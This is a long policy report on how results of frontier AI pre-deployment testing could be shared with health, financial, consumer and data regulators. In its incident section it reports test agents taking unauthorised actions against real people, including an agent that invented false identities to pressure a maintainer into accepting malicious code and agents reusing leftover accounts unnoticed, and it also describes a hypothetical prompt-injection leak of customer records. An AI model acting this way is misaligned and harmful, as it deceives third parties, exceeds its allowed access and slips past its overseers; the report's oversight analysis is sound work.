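# How Findings from Frontier AI Testing Can Reach Health, Financial, Consumer and Data Regulators

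## Who tests frontier models and why sector regulators are outside the arrangement

In a pre-deployment test, the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or an outside body, evaluates the model before its public release. Most of this testing focuses on the most capable general-purpose models, which are trained by a small number of companies known as frontier developers, or labs. Since late 2023, governments have set up institutes that test the labs' models, and a few private organisations do similar work. Much of the testing concerns national security, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The same models also run inside products that hospitals, banks and retailers use every day, but the authorities that enforce the law in those fields, known as sector regulators, are seldom party to the testing agreements.

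### What a test yields

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this testing in detail. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The least resource-intensive method is a bank of questions. The model answers them, and a second model scores the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Agent tests are more demanding. Evaluators connect the model to software tools and set it a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find something hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists converse with the model and try, for instance, to get its help with the steps of a particular crime. This produces transcripts and a specialist's judgment of how useful the help was. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people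 who have only existing tools such as internet search. Testers also attack the safeguards themselves to find vulnerabilities, meaning specific ways of getting the model to comply with a request it ought to refuse.

Any of these results can count as a finding if it bears on a risk and comes with the conditions under which the testers obtained it. The conditions matter because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out; better prompts, extra training or added tools can raise performance. Scores can also overstate ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and its pilot scheme moved to slower methods when the quick ones raised concerns. The lightest tier took one to two weeks, with quality checks and a report, and the deepest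 could take several weeks. The institute also thought the science was too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. A regulator who receives a finding therefore has evidence only about how one version of a model performed on certain tasks.

Test results depend on which version of the model the testers had. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and usually put filters around them. In a safeguards-off test, the lab reduces or removes these protections so that testers can measure what the model can do. The AI Security Institute wanted such a "helpful only" version alongside the version the public would get. American labs frequently supply government testers with models in this state, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

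Testing a model with its safeguards off can give the opposite result to testing the product as sold. Suppose a model without safeguards writes a workable recipe for a poison, but the released version refuses every time. The recipe shows how much harm could follow if somebody defeated the refusals or stole the model, but almost nothing about how a pharmacy's chatbot will respond to customers. A consumer authority that read only the safeguards-off result would misjudge the product on sale, and one that read only the other result would not know how much the product's safety depends on its filters. Safeguards-off results are also the most hazardous to circulate, since they may include the recipe. The AI Security Institute restricts such material to named lists of staff who need it, and gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name.

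### The testing bodies

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST within the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT). The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the office as CAISI in June 2025. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

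The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The reason is apparently an executive order of 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The testing agreements and most writing about the office use the older name, CAISI. The office's agreements with developers are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

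In June 2026 President Trump added a second channel with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a framework for "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Labs may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the same official both sets the standard and judges which models meet it.

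The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When the tests were settled, a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The NSA's deputy director also did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported later that month in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

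Observers disagree about whether the American system is truly voluntary. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory, and the June order itself disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". That criticism has some basis, because the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this episode as a possible influence on how companies comply. Both views can be right, since the order does not require any lab to hand over a model, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a lab that refuses.

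The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release. Its remit has been wider than CAISI's, with early priorities that included whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice is safe. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it too has depended on the labs' agreement.

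The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand information about general-purpose models and access to them under the EU's AI Act. By contrast, independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, see an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to show it to them.

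### Four kinds of sector regulator

The authorities that might use the findings fall into four groups, by the field of law that they enforce.

| Field | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | European Medicines Agency and national authorities |
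| Banking and finance | Federal Reserve; Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Bank of England; Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | European Central Bank and national supervisors |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | National consumer authorities |
| Personal data | FTC and state authorities | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | National data protection authorities |

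Most sector regulators regulate a product or the firm that uses it, not the underlying model. When a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, the FDA reviews the software for that use but does not separately review the general-purpose model it may be built on. The OCC examines national banks and expects them to manage the risks from their suppliers, including AI suppliers.

Consumer and data protection authorities deal more directly with the labs, because labs sell chatbots to the public and train their models on text that contains personal data. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in the country for about a month. But these authorities mostly examine whether a firm misled its customers or had a lawful basis for using their data. They seldom have to decide what an attacker could do with a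 model.

### Why findings stop short of the regulators

Governments built the testing bodies largely with national security in mind, and the choice of recipients reflects this. CAISI's listed partners are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies. No sector regulator is on the list, though it is open-ended. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, whose members are experts on AI and national security.

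In Britain, test findings inform work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The factsheet describes regulators separately, as the bodies that monitor how people use AI in particular settings. This division seems reasonable, since a medicines authority doesn't need to measure how well a model can hack. But a fault in a model can affect every product that relies on it, and a regulator who sees only one product may mistake the fault for a defect in that product or miss it.

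Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals and community banks as operators that should have better access to cybersecurity tools. It also gives a leading role to the Treasury, whose bureaus include the OCC. Neither provision provides for sharing test results with the officials who examine banks or review medical devices, although the order allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

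Regulators can read whatever the testing bodies publish, but in the United States that source has become less dependable. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would reportedly continue testing and working with other agencies. Republican Senator Ted Budd soon asked the White House to let publication resume, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). NIST has since posted assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI could test without a lab's permission because anyone can download it.

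### The problem

A regulator cannot act on a risk it does not know of. Suppose a testing body discovers that hidden instructions in an uploaded document cause a certain model to disclose whatever customer records it can reach, and suppose a bank uses that model in its help desk. The testing body has no power over the bank. The bank's supervisor and the data protection authority can question the bank and require changes, but they have no reason to do so because they do not know of the fault.

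Most outside tests happen with the lab's permission, so sending every finding to every regulator could leave all of them with less information. A lab that expects a finding to lead to a fine or be used in a lawsuit has a reason to refuse the test. It might also agree to a shallower test and withhold the version of its model without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service has noted that a voluntary structure may leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The national security agencies would then lose the findings too.

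The risk that labs will refuse testing can be exaggerated. Labs benefit from testing too, since outside experts may find a fault before customers do, and refusing a government has drawbacks. The risk still limits any scheme that depends on labs' consent, but it matters less for the EU's AI Office, which can require them to cooperate.

### Gateways, onward-sharing rules and use limits

Authorities in other fields have long had to pass on sensitive information without driving away the people who supply it, and the law gives them some tools for this. One is the information gateway, a legal provision that permits a body to pass confidential information to a named recipient for a named purpose. For example, doctors owe their patients confidentiality, but Texas law allows a doctor to tell the state's Department of Public Safety about a patient with certain conditions that could make driving unsafe.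 The provision does not allow the doctor to tell the patient's employer, and it does not require the doctor to report the patient at all.

An onward-sharing rule governs whether a recipient may pass information to somebody else. American schools, for example, may generally give a pupil's records to an outside party only on the condition that it will not pass them on without the consent of the parents, or of the student once an adult. Between public authorities, the body that supplied the information usually has to consent. Without such a rule, a lab that had agreed to let one agency see a transcript might find that a second agency had forwarded it to a third.

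A use limit restricts what a recipient may do with information it properly holds. The US Census Bureau, for example, may use a household's answers only for statistics, so the tax authorities cannot get them to check what the household owes. A use limit on model test findings might let a medicines regulator read a finding and open its own inquiries, but bar it from basing a penalty on that finding. This would reassure a lab's lawyers, but if the regulator could not reproduce the result with its own powers, it would know of a violation it could not punish.

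## Deciding which findings each regulator needs, and what reaches it today

Someone has to decide which findings a gateway should cover before it is drafted. If every regulator received every finding, small offices would get large numbers of transcripts that they have no staff to interpret, and each extra recipient would be another place from which a dangerous result could leak. But if no findings were sent, the bank's supervisor would not know about the fault in the bank's help desk. Three questions can help to sort the findings.

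### Three questions for sorting a finding

A testing body can start by asking whether a finding bears on a duty that the regulator enforces. The subject of the test is a poor guide to this. For example, American law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. The FDA therefore has a direct interest if a model becomes good at finding flaws in insulin pump software, even though hacking may seem like a matter for the police and intelligence agencies.

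The testing body should then ask whether the finding would change a decision the regulator can make, such as approving a product, opening an inspection or planning an emergency exercise. A result can fall within a regulator's field and still be of no use to it. If a model's score on medical exam questions rises from 91% to 93%, no medicines authority will act differently, and it can read the number when the lab publishes it. Testing bodies cannot answer this question alone, because they don't know which decisions are pending unless regulators tell them.

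The last question is whether the finding holds for the model as deployed. Often nobody has checked this. The finding should still reach the regulator, who may need to know about a danger that only a filter prevents, but it has to come with the conditions under which it holds. Which deployed model matters also depends on the harm. Bad medical advice comes from the chatbot the patient uses, but a bank may be attacked using a model it never bought.

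| Type of finding | Regulators with a duty | Decision it could change | Version that testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical advice | FDA, MHRA | Whether to approve a product built on the model, or order a correction | The product on sale, with its own instructions and filters |
| Ability to break into networks | Bank supervisors, data protection authorities, device regulators | How severe an attack firms must prepare for, and how fast they must fix flaws | The strongest version that an attacker could obtain |
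| Manipulation or deception of users | FTC, CMA | Whether to investigate a chatbot or warn the public | The public version, in ordinary conversation |
| Disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it | ICO and other data protection authorities | Whether to restrict a use of data, or which precautions to demand | The model connected to the tools and records that a customer would give it |

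### Breaking into a network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model attacks on its own, over many steps. This one imitates the computers of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that they planted none in Zero Energy.

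GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The widely quoted figures of five hours and $50 describe its best run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought more time or different prompts might have helped it.

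Bank supervisors can use this result. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of how well financial firms keep running through disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. The scenario writers must decide how many firms an attacker could strike together. At the median price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 in model usage, so money would hardly limit the number.

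The supervisor could not conclude from this test that GPT-6.2 Astra can steal from a bank. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching the network and responding. Large banks employ such teams, and the test did not show whether the model could hide from one. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder who had already got into the network would, but without any passwords. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

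AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, and warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect public deployment. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. On a simple reading, the finding fails the third question.

That reading is too simple for a bank, because an attacker can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its files, and remove its refusals. In 2026 AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Nobody has shown that the same lag applies to Zero Energy, but if it does, attackers could have a comparable model without safeguards between about March and June 2027. The supervisor should therefore treat the result as a forecast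 with a wide margin of error.

A data protection authority could use it too. European and British law requires firms to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art. When a firm loses its customers' records, the authority must decide whether the firm's defences met that standard, and evidence of what a $168 attack can do is relevant. But the invented company had no real customers, so the test did not show whether the model would look for personal records or how many it could take.

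### Models that acted against real people

The second British finding came about by accident. In July 2026 AISI carried out 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

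Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, and Sol in 1 of 35. These figures would be misleading if a supervisor used them as failure rates. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

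A bank supervisor would learn more from how AISI caught the behaviour than from how often it occurred. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems could make the same mistake, so its supervisor could ask whether it monitors its agents in real time and restricts their internet access, as AISI now does. The NCSC's chief technology officer made a similar point in Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), saying that detection after the event will not be enough.

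Other incidents are also a reason to ask about ordinary precautions. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. None of this shows that a bank's customer-service agent would invent false identities. AISI tested configurations that nobody can buy and saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

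A data protection authority would look for different details in the same account. The agent collected information about identifiable people and contacted some of them. The authority would want to know what it collected, where the data went, and whether the institute or the lab was legally responsible. The institute held the finding and might also have been a subject of the inquiry. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, the users the agent had approached, and other affected parties, and it planned an outside review by METR. The published summary does not mention the ICO. A testing body should not alone decide whether a regulator hears about an incident in its own tests, even when it behaves as openly as AISI did here.

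### Clinical advice, deception and personal data

There are few findings on clinical advice to sort. AISI's list of publications up to November 2026 includes dozens of items on hacking, biology, safeguards and test methods, but no title on medical advice to patients. Suppose a testing body did find that a model recommends twice the safe dose of a child's painkiller when a parent gives the child's weight in pounds. If a company had built a medical product on that model, the finding would be relevant to an MHRA duty and could justify an urgent correction. The MHRA would first have to find out which products use the model, and which version they use. It would also need a test of the product itself, because the company may have added a dose calculator that corrects the error, or instructions that make it worse.

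If the parent had instead asked a general chatbot that nobody sells for medical use, the medicines regulator might have no power to act. It would then be up to the FTC or the CMA to decide whether the lab had misled customers about what the chatbot could safely do. The same fault can fall to different regulators depending on how a company markets the product, which a testing body usually can't know when it runs the test.

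AISI's work on deception offers more that a consumer authority could use. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. AISI based the test on how real users ask the question, which makes it more relevant to a consumer authority than the false identities in the July incident, where the agent targeted a software volunteer and was not selling anything. An authority could ask a company to explain why its public chatbot claimed to be human, but it would have little to act on if only an altered test version had done so.

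AISI has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which it published in *Science* in December 2025. A consumer authority would find these results harder to apply, because persuasion is lawful and is the purpose of most advertising. The authority would need evidence that a company's product pressed customers towards choices against their interests, or hid who was paying for the advice.

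Testing has produced more findings relevant to personal data than to medicine. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, and without being given a file of personal records, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A data protection authority could reasonably respond by revising its guidance to ask firms to consider what an agent might infer as well as what they let it open. Anyone can install OpenClaw, so the tested system is fairly close to one a firm might use. But the experiment covered one agent in one organisation, which is too little to show how often an agent would identify somebody.

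### The channels that exist

Regulators mostly learn of findings by reading what is published, as everyone else does. Labs publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards, usually when they release the model. In its GPT-6.2 card, dated 17 November, OpenAI put both GPT-6.2 models in its top category of hacking risk. Private evaluators also publish findings. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

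Public reports can influence a regulator without any formal channel. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee cited recent incidents to illustrate how hard AI agents are to control. It judged that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

Regulators that rely on publication may get findings late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Publishers also choose what to leave out and whether to publish at all. In June, for example, the American government told CAISI to pause its public reports.

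The closest thing the United States has to a standing channel is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. Its initial members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Defense's representatives included the National Security Agency, and Energy's included ten of its national laboratories. Members help develop tests and take part in joint risk assessments. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, but NIST's announcement does not name those that joined later.

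The named members do not include the FDA, the FTC, the Federal Reserve or the OCC. The NIH is in the same department as the FDA, but it funds and conducts medical research and does not approve devices. One of the unnamed agencies could be a sector regulator, but the group's stated purpose is national security and public safety, and membership would not by itself entitle the regulator's inspectors to use what they heard there.

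Executive Order 14409 created another body that sounds promising, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. The White House (2026) launched the programme, now called Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it in voluntary collaboration with industry (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Its job is to collect reports of software flaws, confirm them, prevent duplicate searches and speed up repairs.

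Banks stand to gain from this. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that a flaw at any of their software suppliers can quickly become their own problem. But Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, not findings about AI models. Suppose a model discovers a flaw in a file-transfer program that hundreds of banks use. The clearinghouse confirms the flaw, the program's maker fixes it and the banks install the fix. An OCC examiner may still not know which model found the flaw, how much help it needed, or whether it could find another. Gold Eagle also doesn't replace existing rules on disclosing flaws and reporting incidents, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

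The same order sets up a process for measuring models' hacking ability, but the measurements are classified. The order provides for sharing them with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention bank examiners or device reviewers. The Treasury, which contains the OCC, helps run the process and so will hold some of the results, but an examiner without a security clearance could not read them.

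Britain has a more useful link, at least for finance. The Bank of England convenes the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which financial authorities and firms prepare for disruption. Its members include the Bank, the FCA, the Treasury, eight of the largest banks and the NCSC, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The NCSC also advises AISI on its cyber ranges, so AISI's knowledge can reach bank supervisors through the NCSC. Computing does not list AISI itself as a member of the group, nor the MHRA, the CMA or the ICO.

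### How financial authorities learned about Mythos

The British link was first seriously tested in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company held back general release. Only about 40 organisations, most of them American, had access, according to CMS's *AI and cyber risk*.

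On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada also held an emergency session, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.

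Reuters (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by 12 April officials from the Bank of England, the FCA and the British Treasury were in talks with the NCSC about weaknesses the model had exposed. They planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the model was on the agenda of both the resilience group and its AI taskforce.

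The financial authorities thus appear to have learned of the model's abilities mainly from Anthropic's disclosure and, in Britain, from the NCSC. AISI had also been assessing the model, and its April evaluation gave regulators an outside account of the model's limits, which a lab's announcement might not provide. For example, AISI reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete a cyber range built around industrial control equipment. It added that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way.

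On 22 April the resilience group met and declared the British financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This claim deserves some scepticism, because the group consists largely of the firms it was judging and the authorities that oversee them, and few British firms can have tried the model. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) describes a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued on 15 May. In November the financial regulators followed it with non-binding practices and warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

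This was a fast emergency response, but it has obvious weaknesses as a model for routine sharing. It depended on a lab choosing to publicise an alarming result, and on a danger so plain that ministers and central bankers took it up themselves. A less alarming finding, such as a chatbot giving poor dosing advice in Welsh, would not prompt a meeting at the Treasury. Finance also had unusual advantages. The resilience group existed before the model did, and in Washington the Treasury could gather the banks within days. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) brought banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators together again on 27 April to discuss cyber risk.

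### Whether regulators should help to choose the tests

A sceptic could argue that better channels would carry little of value to most regulators, because testing bodies look for national-security dangers and regulators deal with other harms. The record largely supports this for medicines and consumer protection. Even AISI, whose remit is wider than CAISI's, has published nothing with a title about clinical advice, and it has done much less work on persuasion and disclosure than on hacking.

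The objection is much weaker for security. Banks, hospitals and holders of personal data must all defend their networks, so a test of hacking ability is relevant to duties that several regulators enforce. National-security tests can also reveal things nobody was looking for, such as the false identities in July. But that discovery was partly luck, and a medicines authority cannot rely on other organisations' tests to produce the findings it needs by chance.

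One reply is that regulators should help choose the tests, and there are partial precedents for this. The NIH sits on TRAINS, which shows that a health agency can help design tests. The British government has considered standard tests for the AI models that banks use, after the Bank of England warned that voluntary monitoring was neither frequent nor systematic enough, according to Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting*.

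Time before release is short, though: AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra on its range for only four days. If four kinds of regulator each added questions, the testers would do every test less thoroughly, and the lab might question why its future inspectors were choosing the tests. A regulator would do better to influence the range while AISI is building it. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI is already changing the design for the next version. A bank supervisor could ask for a security team that fights back and a simulated payment system, and neither request would use any of the lab's time.

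Tests of clinical advice and of deception mostly don't need to happen before release. The version that matters is the one on sale, and a regulator can usually get access to it as any customer does, without a testing agreement. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running and scoring tests, so a medicines authority would need clinicians to write realistic cases more than it would need new software. But it would learn of a fault only after release, when patients might already have acted on the advice. If testers could have seen the fault earlier, as with a wrong dose that the model gives with or without its filters, the authority has a good reason to ask a testing body to run the same cases before the next version comes out.

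## What testing agreements let a testing body pass on

If the OCC asks CAISI for a finding about the model in a bank's help desk, whether CAISI may share it depends first on the testing agreement, the contract or memorandum under which the lab supplied the model. The agreements with frontier labs are unpublished, but NIST, CAISI's parent body, has published the agreement for another of its programmes, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests text chatbots volunteered by their makers. The ARIA agreement does not set the terms for frontier testing, but a regulator's lawyer can learn from it which clauses to look for.

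### Reading the ARIA agreement

Under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, test users talk to a company's chatbot through a NIST website, while the chatbot runs on the company's servers. One of the three test scenarios is a meal planner. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and the planner suggests chicken satay. A consumer authority investigating this would want the conversation, the scores NIST's assessors gave it, and the login details NIST used, so that it could repeat the test.

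The authority's lawyer should first check what counts as confidential. The ARIA agreement treats the connecting software and login details as proprietary, but not the chatbot's answers, so the satay conversation can circulate. A lab might prefer a broader definition that covers everything its model produces, since a frontier model's answers can reveal how the lab trained it. That definition would make the conversation confidential.

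The purpose clause lets NIST use the software and login details only for research on how the chatbot's conversations with users create risks and other effects, so NIST could not log in again to run a check the authority requested for an investigation. However, the clause covers only the proprietary material and does not restrict what anybody does with the answers.

The agreement lists NIST, the contractors who run the website, and other companies that submit systems to ARIA as recipients, but no other government agency. NIST may publish the conversation and the scores, so this omission matters mainly for the login details, which NIST may not redistribute unless the agreement explicitly allows it.

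NIST keeps title to any inventions its employees make during the research. The agreement does not specify who owns the results, but the right to disclose them should matter more to a regulator. NIST may disclose the results at its own discretion once the data are anonymous, and the company has no right to review a draft or delay disclosure. Review clauses are common in research contracts and could delay a finding until after the product's launch.

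The company may publish its own chatbot's answers but not the rest of the conversation. If the authority asked the company to share a copy voluntarily, it might therefore receive the satay recipe without the user's message about the allergy.

Even with this much freedom to publish, the authority might not learn what it needs. The contractors remove users' and assessors' personal details before NIST gets the data, so NIST could not say who received the recipe. The agreement also permits a company to identify itself as the source of answers in a NIST publication, which suggests that NIST may publish them without naming the product. NIST may also remove answers that people could consider offensive or inappropriate, which could include the ones a regulator would most want to see.

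The timing of a request matters because NIST must delete the software and login details within 60 days of the end of the project, except for one copy kept to prove that it followed the rules. After that, it could not repeat the test even if the company had no objection. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, and it otherwise expires on 1 February 2027. A company that withdraws after a bad result can stop further testing, but NIST may keep using the answers it already has.

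Many confidentiality agreements let the recipient disclose whatever a court or statute requires. ARIA's agreement has no such general clause, though a contract could not override a statute anyway. The agreement does preserve whistleblowers' rights, so a NIST employee who believed that the planner posed a substantial and specific danger to public health could still tell an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. These rights protect an employee who reports a danger, but they are not a routine way to inform the FDA.

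### What the oversight disclaimer would mean for a regulator

The agreement provides that NIST will not test chatbots for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". This disclaimer probably does not limit how regulators can use the findings, even though oversight is their job. It describes why NIST runs the test, and the company acknowledges it in a clause on what the company may claim about government endorsement. The consumer authority has not signed the agreement, and nothing in it forbids the authority from reading a published conversation and opening an inquiry.

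But the disclaimer would weaken the finding as evidence. If the authority tried to fine the company because of the satay conversation, the company's lawyers would point out that NIST had called the research exploratory. The authority would do better to treat the conversation as a tip and put the same question to the version of the planner on sale. That check is easy for a meal planner but impossible for a frontier model with its safeguards off, because nobody sells that version. A similar disclaimer in a frontier agreement would therefore be a much bigger problem for a regulator.

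The disclaimer also means that the authority could not commission NIST to test a product under this agreement, and that a company could not present a good result as official approval. An FDA reviewer should therefore not accept participation in ARIA as evidence that a product is safe.

NIST presumably included the wording to reassure companies that volunteering would not amount to an inspection. That seems fair when the results are public. If a frontier agreement used the same disclaimer and kept the results secret, a regulator might never see the finding, and would have trouble relying on it if it did.

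### CAISI's agreements with the labs

When CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST published a description of them but not their texts. NIST said it planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute. It did not mention any regulator or say who would decide whether to publish a result.

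NIST has since renegotiated these arrangements. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs". NIST has not published the new texts either, and no copy released under a freedom-of-information request appears to be circulating.

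NIST said in its May announcement that the agreements "support information-sharing" and are meant to ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities". The invitation to evaluators from across government is broad enough to include an FDA scientist, but the lab may have agreed to let her help CAISI with its test without agreeing to let her colleagues use the results to review a medical device. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which would keep some results from most regulators even if the lab had agreed to share them.

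Some findings have become public through the labs. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about security improvements they had made after tests by CAISI and the British institute, and NIST (2025) referred readers to those posts. A regulator could also ask a lab directly what CAISI told it. This might be quicker than negotiating with CAISI, but the lab would have a reason to report only the flaws it had fixed.

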